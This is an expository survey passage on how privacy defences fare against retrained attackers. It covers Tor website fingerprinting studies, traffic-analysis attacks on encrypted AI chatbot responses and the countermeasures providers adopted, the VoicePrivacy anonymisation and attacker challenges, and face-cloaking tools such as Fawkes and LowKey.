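Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025) directly compared scripted and human browsing in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (published in PoPETs in 2026). They paid 30 people to browse 20 popular sites, including YouTube, Amazon and Reddit, for over 100 hours in total. A scripted browser visited the same sites and produced 8,000 samples per site, compared with 800 from the people. Each sample is 5,000 consecutive packets from anywhere in a session, because an eavesdropper may not know where a page load begins.

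They trained nine attacks on different parts of this data. The table gives average recall for four of them. Guessing would score 5%.

| Training data | Test data | Var-CNN | WFNet | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | 98.9% | 96.5% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Human | Human | 77.4% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| Human | A person not in the training data | 51.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
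| Scripted | Human | 5.1% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 4.4% |

Attacks trained on scripts were almost useless against people. The second row probably overstates how well the attacks work, because samples cut from one person's session could end up in both training and test data. The third row is closer to what an eavesdropper faces with a new victim.

The fall would probably be smaller on Tor, because attacks there mostly use the start of a page load, which varies less from person to person. Song and colleagues recorded traffic from an ordinary Chromium browser on a university's wireless network, and many of their samples come from the middle of a session, where the traffic depends on what the person watched or scrolled through.

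Better training data restored much of the lost accuracy. To produce it cheaply, Song and colleagues had two AI agents browse ten of the sites. The first, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a screenshot and a persona, such as a price-sensitive shopper, and writes a single instruction, for example to click on the first product. The second carries out the instruction in a real browser, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. The system scores its own prompts, favouring those whose instructions work quickly and differ from recent ones, and replaces the worst fifth every ten rounds.

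In tests with five and ten sites, adding the agents' traffic to the human training data raised accuracy on an unseen person from 50.3% to 84.9% for Tik-Tok and from 53.6% to 77.3% for NetCLR, another of the nine attacks. According to the paper's abstract, the agents' traffic brought accuracy "into the 80% range", but reaching that range also required human data. With the agents' traffic alone, NetCLR reached 51.8% and an attack called TMWF reached 60.3%. More scripted data hardly helped, and most attacks stayed below 17% even with 8,000 samples per site.

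A defence therefore can't rely on attackers having poor training data. Using people costs about $35 per gigabyte of recorded traffic. The paper gives two prices for using agents, $10 per gigabyte in one place and under $30 for ten gigabytes in another. At those prices, the 7 gigabytes it used per site cost roughly $20 to $70.

### Genuine Tor traffic

Unlike a guard, an exit relay can label other people's visits for training, because it looks up each site's domain name. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) therefore studied an attacker who runs both. The attacker trains a model on genuine labelled traces from the exit relay, then uses it at the guard.

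The Triplet Fingerprinting model uses a neural network to turn each trace into a list of numbers that is similar for visits to the same site. It keeps an average list for every site and gives a new trace the label of the nearest average. Each new visit updates its site's average, so the model keeps up with changes without being retrained from scratch.

To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues replaced domain names with coded labels, stored no traces and never classified real users' traffic at a guard. They ran the main test at the exit relay, where the model predicted each visit before learning from it. It processed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites in one week of July 2020. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored 5 popular sites, below 80% for 25 sites and about 60% for all 100.

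Accuracy varied widely between sites. In a second set with sites of mixed popularity, overall accuracy was also about 60%, but for 262 of the 307 sites that appeared, the attack missed more than three quarters of the visits. The average was pulled up by one site with over 15,000 traces, which the model recognised almost perfectly. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that those traces were Tor Browser checking for updates.

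They also compared models trained on genuine visits with models trained on scripted ones. For one set of five sites, the model trained on genuine visits had an average precision of 0.52, where 1 is perfect, and the model trained on scripted visits had 0.03. These sites were the most favourable of the ten sets they tried, and for some others even the genuine data gave 0.05 or less. Besides the unnatural traffic, the scripted model was at a disadvantage because its crawler loaded each page on its list only ten times and usually loaded only one page per site, while real visitors could go to any page.

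Moving the model from the exit to the guard also lowers accuracy, because the network changes the order of packets. In a test with scripted visits to 50 sites, accuracy was 76.2% at the exit and 65.1% at the guard. With 750 sites, it fell from 52.2% to 34.1%.

Shadbeh and colleagues reported a much more worrying result in 2026. They recorded all their traffic at their own guard. Scripted clients visited 103 monitored pages, and real users supplied the unmonitored traffic. They trained Deep Fingerprinting on visits from a client in Australia and tested it on visits from one in Canada. With ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one, it achieved 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall.

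They suggest three reasons why their attack did so much better: they trained and tested at the same relay, they labelled single pages instead of whole domains, and they had many more traces per label than the ten or so that some sites had in the earlier study. They can't tell which mattered most, because the earlier data no longer exists in a shareable form.

Another difference is that Shadbeh and colleagues tested the attack on scripted visits to monitored pages, like those in training, while the 2022 study's main test used real visits. Their result shows that real background traffic doesn't swamp the attack, but not how often the attack would recognise a monitored page when a person opens it, scrolls and clicks.

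Their tests also show how easily a defence can be credited with a drop in recall caused by a mismatch between the training and testing connections. Robust Fingerprinting, the strongest attack against most defences in the laboratory, had a recall of 3.1% when trained on the Australian client's traffic and tested on the Canadian client's. Recall was 96.8% when the training data included traffic from both clients. The attack relies on timing, and the Australian client's round trip to the guard took about 150 milliseconds longer.

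A large public dataset now allows more realistic tests. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, describe GTT23, which they collected with eight exit relays over 13 weeks of 2023. It contains 13.9 million circuits to 1.14 million domains, with the domain names in coded form. They also surveyed 28 earlier datasets and found they contained only web traffic, mostly home pages of popular sites loaded by automated tools.

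Half of the genuine circuits in GTT23 carried 25 cells or fewer, which is at most 10.5 kilobytes of content, while over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes. Most circuits therefore never carried a full page. The dataset holds only one visit for 80% of the domains, so an attacker who waits for genuine examples of an unpopular site may never collect enough to train on.

Shadbeh and colleagues discarded circuits of fewer than 200 cells, which removed 99.4% of the background circuits that had passed their earlier filters. A real attacker could do the same, since the smallest monitored page took about 300 cells. But the ratio of ten unmonitored visits to one monitored visit applies only to circuits big enough to have carried a monitored page.

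### Websites that change after training

Laboratory researchers usually record training and test data at the same time. *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting* (Wang and Goldberg, 2016) points out that their training data may therefore be fresher than an attacker's. Sites change their layout, images and advertisements, and a model trained on the old version gradually stops recognising the new one. Researchers call this concept drift.

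Shadbeh and colleagues trained five attacks once and tested them on new visits from the same client two and six months later. The table shows recall for three of the attacks.

| Attack | At training | After 2 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 95.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Tik-Tok | 94.1% | 81.4% | 54.6% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 95.5% | 87.5% | 67.3% |

Precision fell less, from 98.5% to 83.6% for Deep Fingerprinting over the six months, so an outdated model mostly misses visits and raises comparatively few extra false alarms. Robust Fingerprinting declined least over that period, although it had performed very poorly when the connection changed.

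The attacker can recover by recording the sites again, which takes little effort when the visits are scripted. In the test between Australia and Canada, Deep Fingerprinting trained on 70 traces per page detected 90% of monitored visits with 0.5% false alarms. Recording that many traces for 103 pages takes 7,210 visits. At 45 seconds each, the longest the crawler normally waited, one machine needs about 90 hours, so an attacker who repeats this every two months would spend less than four days on each round. Randomised defences increase the work, because the attacker needs more traces or several defended copies of each trace.

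Routine retraining also removes any advantage a new defence has over an attacker's old model, because the new recordings include whatever padding the software now adds. This happens even if the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.

### Rare visits and false alarms

If a share p of all visits go to monitored sites, R is the attack's recall and F the share of other visits that it wrongly flags, then

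precision = p · R / [p · R + (1 − p) · F]

Suppose 1% of visits are to monitored sites, and an attack has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 visits, 100 are to monitored sites, and the attack flags 70 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 70 of the 169 flagged visits are to monitored sites, a precision of 41%.

A defence can lower the attacker's precision without hiding the monitored sites any better. If it made more unmonitored sites resemble the monitored ones, so that the false-positive rate rose to 3%, there would be 297 false alarms and precision would drop to 19%, while recall would still be 70%. Closed-world accuracy can't measure this protection because it leaves out the unmonitored sites.

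Shadbeh and colleagues measured 95.6% precision, assuming that one visit in 11 was to a monitored page. Their figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. At the same settings, precision would fall to about 73% with 100 unmonitored visits per monitored one, and to 21% with 1,000.

An attacker can trade recall for precision by raising the threshold for an alarm, or can train on more background traffic. At 90% recall, increasing the unmonitored training traces from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 0.2%. With 100 unmonitored visits for every monitored one, this raised precision from 53% to 80%. Outside information can help even more. An attacker who can check whether anyone on Tor visited the site at that moment, for example through domain lookup records, can discard most false alarms for rarely visited sites. A defence against such an attacker therefore has to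 lower recall.

### Defences already in use

Cherubin and colleagues could not test defences on genuine traffic because Tor's users would have had to be running the defences already. Tor has a general padding mechanism, the circuit padding framework, which grew out of WTF-PAD. The client and a relay run small programs called state machines, which schedule dummy cells in response to events such as the arrival of a cell. But Tor has used the framework mainly to disguise how clients set up connections to onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. This hides the type of circuit but does little to hide which ordinary website someone is visiting.

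Padding that ends at the middle relay would hinder the attacker in the 2022 study. The middle relay removes the dummy cells, so an exit relay would record genuine visits without the defence. Traces from the attacker's own client would include the defence but not genuine browsing. The attacker could combine the two by simulating the padding on the exit relay's traces, much as researchers do when they test a defence. This works well for defences that only add dummies but is less reliable for those that delay real cells, because the delays change how the page loads.

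Tor has also deployed Conflux, which is meant to improve speed but affects fingerprinting too. Conflux splits a page's traffic between two circuits that have different guards and share an exit relay, and it prefers whichever circuit is faster at the moment. Shadbeh and colleagues recorded new traffic after Tor introduced Conflux and trained their attacks on it, so their test used a retrained attacker on the live network. In about 65% of visits, less than half of the page's cells passed through their guard.

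When Deep Fingerprinting was trained on a client in Australia and tested on one in Canada, its recall was 28.7% and its precision 55.8%, compared with 92.2% and 95.6% before Conflux. The two tests used different lists of pages, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a fall. Robust Fingerprinting did better when the training client was in Britain, where the connection was more like the Canadian one, with 55.7% recall and 53.7% precision. Earlier re-tests of TrafficSliver on the real network found a similar benefit from splitting traffic.

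Conflux's protection depends on the attacker's guard being no faster than the other guard. To imitate a guard with a better connection, Shadbeh and colleagues added 128 milliseconds to the round-trip time of every guard but their own. Their guard then carried the first part of the page, which is the most useful part for fingerprinting, far more often. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, recall rose from 18.9% to 73.6% for Deep Fingerprinting and from 52.2% to 88.1% for Robust Fingerprinting. Conflux gives no protection against an internet provider, which sees both circuits.

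Padding against fingerprinting has gone further in commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a customer's traffic and send it through the company's server. Maybenot, a software library that Tobias Pulls and Ethan Witwer presented in 2023, extends the ideas of Tor's framework to other programs. Its state machines can briefly delay real packets as well as send dummies. The Swedish company Mullvad built DAITA on Maybenot and began offering it to customers in 2024. DAITA makes all packets the same size and adds dummy traffic between the customer and the server. As with Tor, attackers can run the software themselves, so testing DAITA also requires a retrained attacker.

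Pulls and colleagues have since tried to make retraining less useful by generating a new defence for each connection, so the attacker can't record traffic from the exact state machines that will protect the victim's next visit. Changing the defence every time removes a weakness of AWA, a similar approach in which each user keeps one secret version.

In the earlier two-site example, one version of the defence gives site A 20 packets and site B 30, and the other does the reverse. If a user keeps one version, an attacker who learns which site the user visited once, perhaps because the user posted a comment there, can work out the version and identify every later visit. If the software picks a version at random for each visit, knowing the site for one visit doesn't help identify the next, and the attacker's accuracy stays at 50%.

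New versions of a defence don't help if they all leave the same feature of the traffic intact. As with AWA, the attacker can produce many versions and train on all of them, so a fair test has to include an attacker who does this.

### Encrypted traffic from AI chatbots

Chatbots leak information in much the same way as websites. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and most services send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but adds a constant number of bytes, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the text inside.

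In 2024, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed chatbots' answers from the lengths of their tokens. Their attack extracts the sequence of lengths, for example 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6 characters, and uses a second language model trained to write plausible sentences that fit. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to every chunk it sends, as the researchers had suggested.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) study an eavesdropper with a simpler goal, detecting whether a conversation is about a particular topic, which is possible even when a service sends several tokens at once. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets,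 and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data.

They scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in these tests. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text says above 98%, but its table puts four of the 17 slightly lower.)

The paper also projects what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. For the same number of models, 17, it gives 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The 100% is much less certain than it sounds, because it apparently means only that the test produced no false alarms among about 2,340 unrelated conversations. Several other entries in the table are exactly what one, three or four false alarms would produce. With a single false alarm, precision would have been about 4%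 when finding 20% of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

They tested three countermeasures. Random padding adds text of random length to each chunk, as Cloudflare does. Batching holds tokens back and sends several together. Injection adds fake packets at random moments, which keeps the answer streaming but makes the traffic two to three times as large. The table gives their summary results for GPT-4o mini, a model on which the countermeasures worked relatively poorly.

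| Countermeasure | Traffic | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Live, from Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of 5 tokens | Simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | Simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or never state that they retrained the classifier for each row. They probably did, because they collected separate datasets with and without padding and report the median of five training runs for each. The drops of only 3 to 5 points also suggest retraining, since a classifier trained only on unpadded traffic would probably have done worse on packet sizes absent from its training data.

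Random padding still leaves an attacker with a lot of information. Suppose a service sends an answer in 200 chunks and adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each, with every number equally likely. This hides the length of any one token well, but the total padding averages 1,500 bytes, with a standard deviation of only about 65. An attacker who subtracts 1,500 from the total size can therefore estimate the length of the whole answer quite precisely. The padding also doesn't change the timing of the chunks.

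Real traffic provides better evidence about batching than the simulation does. Some providers already sent tokens in groups, probably for reasons unrelated to security, so every classifier for those models had trained on batched traffic. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models sent an estimated 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%. It scored 91% against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku at 6 tokens and 84% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at nearly 18. In the simulation, batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. The providers' models differ in other ways, but the Qwen results give reason to doubt that batches of five are enough.

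The effect of injection varied just as much between models. When the attacker used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but only from 98.2% to 93.8% for GPT-4o mini, and it rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes today's attacks impractical, although a score of 92.9% is still high. Their results without padding give this judgement some support. The attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main test, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when one conversation in 10,000 was a target and the attacker tried to find a tenth of the targets.

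That margin may not last. On a set of 121,111 conversations with another model, GPT-4o, all the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An attacker can also combine evidence from several messages or conversations by the same person, which none of these tests allowed.

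## Voice anonymisation challenges

Designers of Tor defences mostly chose their own tests, but voice anonymisation researchers share a common test, the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition held every two years since 2020. Since 2022, its privacy score has come from a retrained attacker. The scores were still too favourable to the defences, as the organisers found when they held a second competition for building better attackers.

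### Changing a voice and recognising it again

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that it sounds like someone else, called a pseudo-speaker, but keeps the words. A call centre could anonymise calls before sending them to an outside company for analysis. The company may want to measure callers' emotions, so the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge also required entrants to preserve emotion, as Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*.

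Most systems separate the voice from the rest of the recording and replace it. One of the organisers' example systems works like this:

1. It extracts the pitch curve, a set of features describing the spoken sounds, and an x-vector, a list of 512 numbers describing the speaker's voice.
2. From a pool of other speakers, it finds the 200 x-vectors least like the original and averages a random 100 of them.
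3. It synthesises new speech from the averaged x-vector and the original pitch and sounds.

The anonymised speech has a new voice but keeps much of the original speaker's intonation and rhythm, and the features that represent the speech sounds may also carry information about who is speaking.

To re-identify someone, an attacker needs recordings of known people, called enrolment speech. A speaker-verification network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. The attacker averages the embeddings of a known person's recordings, compares the average with the embedding of the anonymised recording, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ. Raising θ causes more misses and fewer false alarms. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal:

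EER = P_false alarm(θ) = P_miss(θ)

A higher equal error rate (EER) means better privacy for the user, and at 50% the attacker does no better than chance. The 2024 test has 997 same-speaker comparisons and 20,653 different-speaker comparisons. At an EER of 40%, the attacker would miss about 400 true matches and accept about 8,300 false ones. The EER on unprotected speech was 4.6%.

### Ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers

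*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) defines three attackers, who differ in how they use the anonymisation software. The EER on unprotected speech that year was 3.29%.

| Attacker | Enrolment speech | Network trained on | EER in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original speech | Over 50% for many systems |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Original speech | 33% to 43% for the best systems |
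| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised speech | 16% to 26% for the best systems |

The ignorant and lazy-informed attackers are static, because neither trains a network on anonymised speech. The semi-informed attacker is retrained on such speech. It has the user's software but doesn't know which random numbers the software drew for each recording, much like an eavesdropper who runs a copy of a randomised Tor defence.

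An EER above 50% means that the network rates the true speaker as a worse match than other people. That can easily happen when the software is designed to pick a voice unlike the original. Such an EER offers less protection than it appears to, because an attacker who noticed could reverse every answer and turn an EER of 55% into 45%.

An attacker could defeat a system called K2 just by anonymising the enrolment speech. This lowered the equal error rate from over 50% to 3.75%, almost the same as with no protection. K2 probably changed each person's voice consistently, so two altered recordings of the same person still resembled each other.

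The better systems withstood the lazy-informed attacker but lost much of their apparent protection against the semi-informed attacker, which retrained the network. The ranges in the table don't show exactly how much, because the organisers added the semi-informed attacker after the competition and tested it on only six systems.

In 2022 and 2024, the organisers scored privacy with the semi-informed attacker alone and required entries to reach a minimum EER. The 2024 challenge had four categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the organisers ranked the systems in each category by how well they preserved words and emotion.

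### The 2024 test

Entrants had to apply their software to every recording separately, so a person could have a different pseudo-speaker in each one. (They could also give everyone the same pseudo-speaker.) The privacy test then had four steps:

1. The entrants anonymised 364 hours of audiobook readings by 921 people, about 104,000 recordings in all. These were the attacker's training data.
2. They anonymised the enrolment speech of 29 other people and the test recordings of 40, including those 29.
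3. They trained a network supplied by the organisers, called ECAPA-TDNN, on the anonymised readings. Its input is the energy in different frequency bands over time.
4. They computed the EER separately for women and men and averaged the two.

Entrants also submitted their anonymised speech, and the organisers retrained the network themselves to obtain the official figures.

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems, of which 28 reached an EER of 10% and only six reached 40%. The system with the highest EER, 49.5%, transcribes the recording and has a speech synthesiser read out the text. Apart from the choice of words, this removes nearly everything about the speaker, including most of the emotion. A classifier recognised 71% of emotions in the original speech but 31% in the synthesised speech. Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%.

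The test works only if the attacker's training data goes through the same procedure as the user's speech. One team randomised the training data differently for its two systems, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attacker. One of the two, T10-2, had an EER of 40.4% and otherwise offered the best balance of privacy and usefulness in the top category. The original test of the Tor defence DFD had the same kind of mismatch.

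An average over all recordings can also hide poor protection for some of them. A system called T8-5 picks one of two methods at random for each recording. With a probability of 60% it transcribes and re-speaks the text, and otherwise it uses a form of voice conversion that typically had an EER of no more than 10% on its own. The mixture scored 41.3%. An attacker who could tell the methods apart, and handled each with its own network and threshold, should get the EER down to about

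0.6 × 49.5% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 34%

For the 40% of recordings that went through voice conversion, this attacker would be wrong only about one time in ten.

The main weakness of the test was that the organisers chose the attack before the teams built their defences, whereas in an adaptive evaluation the attack is designed to beat the finished defence. Retraining adapted the weights of the attacker's network to each system, but the network's design, input and training settings stayed the same. The teams had the attacker's code and could adjust their software until the attacker's EER reached the level they wanted.

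### A competition for attackers

The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge opened in September 2024, with teams competing to re-identify speakers anonymised by seven systems. The organisers chose three of their own baselines and four 2024 entries with an EER above 40%, including T8-5 and T10-2. They left out systems that only transcribe the speech and re-speak the text.

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024) set out the challenge rules in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*. Attackers received the training and enrolment speech in both original and anonymised form, the anonymised test recordings, and a description of each system. They also had the code for the three baselines and could use a long list of public datasets and pretrained networks. Designers of anonymisation systems could take part, but attacks on their own system counted officially only if they had published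 its code.

The standard retrained attacker had an equal error rate (EER) of 27% to 34% against the baselines and 40% to 43% against the four entries. By the December deadline, 11 teams had submitted 55 sets of results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value.

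One team had the best attack against six of the seven systems. The team started with ResNet34, a network already trained to recognise speakers in ordinary speech, and adapted it to the anonymised training data with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The standard attacker was trained only on anonymised speech.

Another team won against T8-5 with the same type of network as the standard attacker. It trained the network on a mixture of datasets and hid random parts of the training recordings so that the network couldn't rely on any single detail. It also replaced the simple similarity score with a statistical model of how embeddings vary within and between speakers, and trained that model on anonymised speech.

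Other successful teams changed the network's input. One used features from wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, and resized the spectrograms, which are images of how the frequencies in a recording change over time. Another used voice conversion to make the recordings more uniform before comparing them, and tried different distance measures.

Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the 2024 test overestimated the best systems' privacy, although these systems still had an EER above 25%. Their 2026 paper gives the four entries' EER as at least 20% in the discussion but less than 20% in the conclusion. Only the figure in the discussion fits the published reductions, since an EER that fell 18 percentage points from 40% would still be 22%.

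The paper also reports that stronger attacks changed the ranking of the systems. A designer who used the 2024 scores to choose between two methods could therefore have picked the weaker one.

Competitions like this are good evidence that a system is weak, because the teams are motivated to succeed and don't share the designer's assumptions, but they are much poorer evidence that it is strong. These teams had about three months, and the winner of six contests used the same general method each time, so nobody may have looked hard for flaws specific to each system. The organisers define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers, and a competition can only provide an upper limit on that rate.

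### When the attacker generalises poorly

Tomashenko and colleagues attribute some of the high error rates to attackers that generalise poorly. Unlike the attacker in a closed-world test on Tor, the network in the VoicePrivacy test trains on 921 people and then has to recognise others who were not in its training data. It may learn to tell the training speakers apart by details that don't help distinguish other people. Its EER on new speakers will then be high even if the anonymised speech still contains plenty of information about them.

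The ResNet34 attack suggests that in 2024 the standard attacker missed information that was present in the anonymised recordings. The ResNet34 attack adapted its network to the same anonymised speech that the standard attacker had used, so its advantage came from a different network and what that network had already learned about voices. More anonymised copies of the same readings might not have helped much, because they would not have added new speakers.

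Later studies cited in the 2026 paper found that the length of individual sounds and the rhythm of speech also reveal the speaker after anonymisation. Word choice may also identify them. One team in the Attacker Challenge trained an attack on text alone, although the team broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. In audiobooks, two recordings of the same reader may come from the same book and share names or vocabulary. Software that keeps the words can't remove this clue, but the clue may be less useful to an attacker in ordinary conversation.

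Even the best attackers had to judge each test recording separately, a restriction that a real attacker might not face. The training recordings, which come from the same audiobook collection as the test recordings, average about 13 seconds. An interview or a phone call contains many stretches of speech that long from one person, and an attacker could combine the evidence from all of them.

### The attacker in the 2026 edition

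*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, replaces the standard attacker with a stronger one that begins with pretraining, like the ResNet34 attack. The new attacker combines the old frequency-band input with features from WavLM, a network pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. The organisers trained the attacker on about 9,000 hours of speech from several voice-conversion programs, because most anonymisation systems use voice conversion. Entrants then fine-tune it on speech from their own system.

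The table compares the old and new attackers on three baselines. B3 re-speaks a phonetic transcript in an artificial voice, B4 regenerates the speech with a neural audio codec, and B5 reduces the spoken sounds to a limited set of codes.

| System | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% |

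B4 had looked safer than B3 but now does worse. Some of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also compares men with women. Those comparisons are easy for an attacker when the software leaves the speaker's gender audible. A fourth baseline, which only shifts the voice's resonances, has an EER of 4.7% and so gives almost no protection.

Results from a new multilingual track suggest that poor generalisation may still be a problem. One baseline, BM3, transcribes the speech and synthesises it again without the original pitch or timing. Its EER is between 45% and 48% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English. The attacker is fine-tuned separately for each language, but the voice-converted speech used to train it came from English audiobooks. BM3 may therefore look safer in the other three languages partly because the attacker performs worse in them. BM3's average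 EER of 40.5% would still put it in the top privacy category.

The rules also forbid entrants from changing the attacker's design or training settings, so the organisers have again fixed the method of attack before seeing the defences. Tomashenko and colleagues recommend that separate teams develop defences and attacks and revise them in turn. Under the 2026 plan, entrants also submit anonymised Mandarin and Japanese speech for a future Attacker Challenge, which would be another round of this kind.

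## Cloaked photographs and artworks

Some tools protect photographs and artworks by altering them before publication. Once someone has copied an altered image, a better defence cannot replace the one in that copy, so the original alteration has to withstand every model that anyone later trains on the copy. Tor's developers, by contrast, can change its padding before the next page loads.

### How Fawkes and LowKey mislead a recogniser

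A face-search company collects named photographs from social media. Its neural network turns each face into an embedding, and pictures of the same person have similar embeddings, much as recordings of the same speaker do in speaker verification. To identify a stranger, the company computes the embedding of a new picture and looks up the name attached to the nearest one in its collection. As Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno point out in *FoggySight* (2020), people can control the photographs they post but not the new picture, which may come from a passer-by or a security camera.

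Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed in *Fawkes* (2020) that people make imperceptible changes to their pictures before posting them. LowKey, a similar tool, followed in January 2021. Both tools compute an adversarial perturbation, or cloak, to mislead face-recognition networks that their designers have access to. The cloak moves a picture's embedding away from where the person's pictures normally lie. The designers hope it will also mislead networks they don't have access to.

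Suppose an embedding were a single number, with Anna's pictures at 2, Ben's at 4 and Clara's at 9. Cloaking moves all of Anna's posted pictures to 8. A security camera's picture of Anna is still at 2, and the nearest picture in the collection is now Ben's, so the search returns Ben's name.

### The static game and the repeated game

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe cloaking as a game between users and whoever trains the recogniser. They call the user the attacker, because cloaked pictures poison the training data. In the terms used for Tor and voices, though, the attacker is whoever trains the recogniser.

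The static game has one round:

1. The user cloaks a set of pictures and posts them.
2. The attacker collects the pictures with the user's name and trains a recogniser.
3. The attacker runs it on a new, unaltered picture of the user. The user wins if the recogniser gives the wrong name and the cloaked pictures still look like the originals.

In the repeated game, the user posts new pictures in every round, and both sides may change their methods. The attacker keeps everything from earlier rounds. If the attacker finds a training method in round 10 that defeats the cloaks of rounds 1 to 5, they can train on those pictures alone, so a better cloak in round 11 doesn't help the user.

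Let F_t be all the recognisers that an attacker can build by year t from pictures posted in year 0. The attacker's best accuracy is then

A(t) = max over f in F_t of P(f names the user correctly)

F_t gains new methods and keeps the old ones, so A(t) can't fall unless the user's face changes, which happens slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures of people at 20 were enough to recognise them at 30.

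### Training on cloaked pictures

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and kept the rest as new pictures to identify. In each test, they cloaked all of one person's posted pictures at the tool's strongest setting and left the other 529 people's pictures uncloaked. They did this for 20 people in turn and averaged the error rates.

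| Recogniser | Posted pictures | Error on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Clean | 8% |
| WebFace | Cloaked with Fawkes or LowKey | 55% to 77% |
| WebFace, retrained on cloaked pictures | Cloaked with Fawkes or LowKey | No higher than for the average user |
| Celeb1M | Cloaked with Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | Half with the original Fawkes, half with 1.0 | 6% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | Clean | 8% |
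| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | Cloaked with LowKey | 16% |

WebFace is an older network that both Fawkes and LowKey misled. To retrain it, the researchers used the public tools to cloak pictures of people other than the 20 test users, without looking at how the tools worked. They then trained the network to identify each person from both clean and cloaked pictures, so that it would learn to give the two kinds similar embeddings. This carried over to people who weren't in the training data. The training used cloaked pictures of 265 people for the original Fawkes, 150 for LowKey and 50 for Fawkes 1.0. The retrained network also resisted both tools on a second collection, which had pictures of 150 celebrities.

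An attacker can also look for the cloak. The researchers trained a detector on clean and cloaked pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. Against LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, it found 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. An attacker could discard the flagged pictures and keep any clean ones, and a single clean picture was enough to weaken the protection considerably. The police could also use a detector to single out people who try to avoid recognition.

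### Waiting for a better recogniser

An attacker may defeat a cloak without training on cloaked pictures. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace, a newer face-recognition network. LowKey misled MagFace, but when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP on faces, LowKey only doubled the model's error rate. Neither network had trained on cloaked pictures, so both count as static attackers, and a cloak that defeats one static attacker may fail against another.

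The dates weaken this evidence for waiting. MagFace came out in March 2021, after the original Fawkes but a month before version 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes had already failed against every network except the one it targeted. These results mainly show that cloaks can fail against networks their designers didn't consider, whether or not those networks are newer. The CLIP attack also took some skill, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the model's resistance, which the researchers then had to restore.

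They tested the effect of time more directly on ordinary image classification. Perturbations computed against four networks from 2015 or earlier reduced those networks' accuracy from 93% to 0%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. On the same images, a network from December 2015 reached 36% and one from October 2020 reached 86%. Progress was uneven, as a network from 2018 reached 79% and two from 2019 reached 61%. These perturbations were also in the images being classified, whereas a cloak is in the images the attacker has collected.

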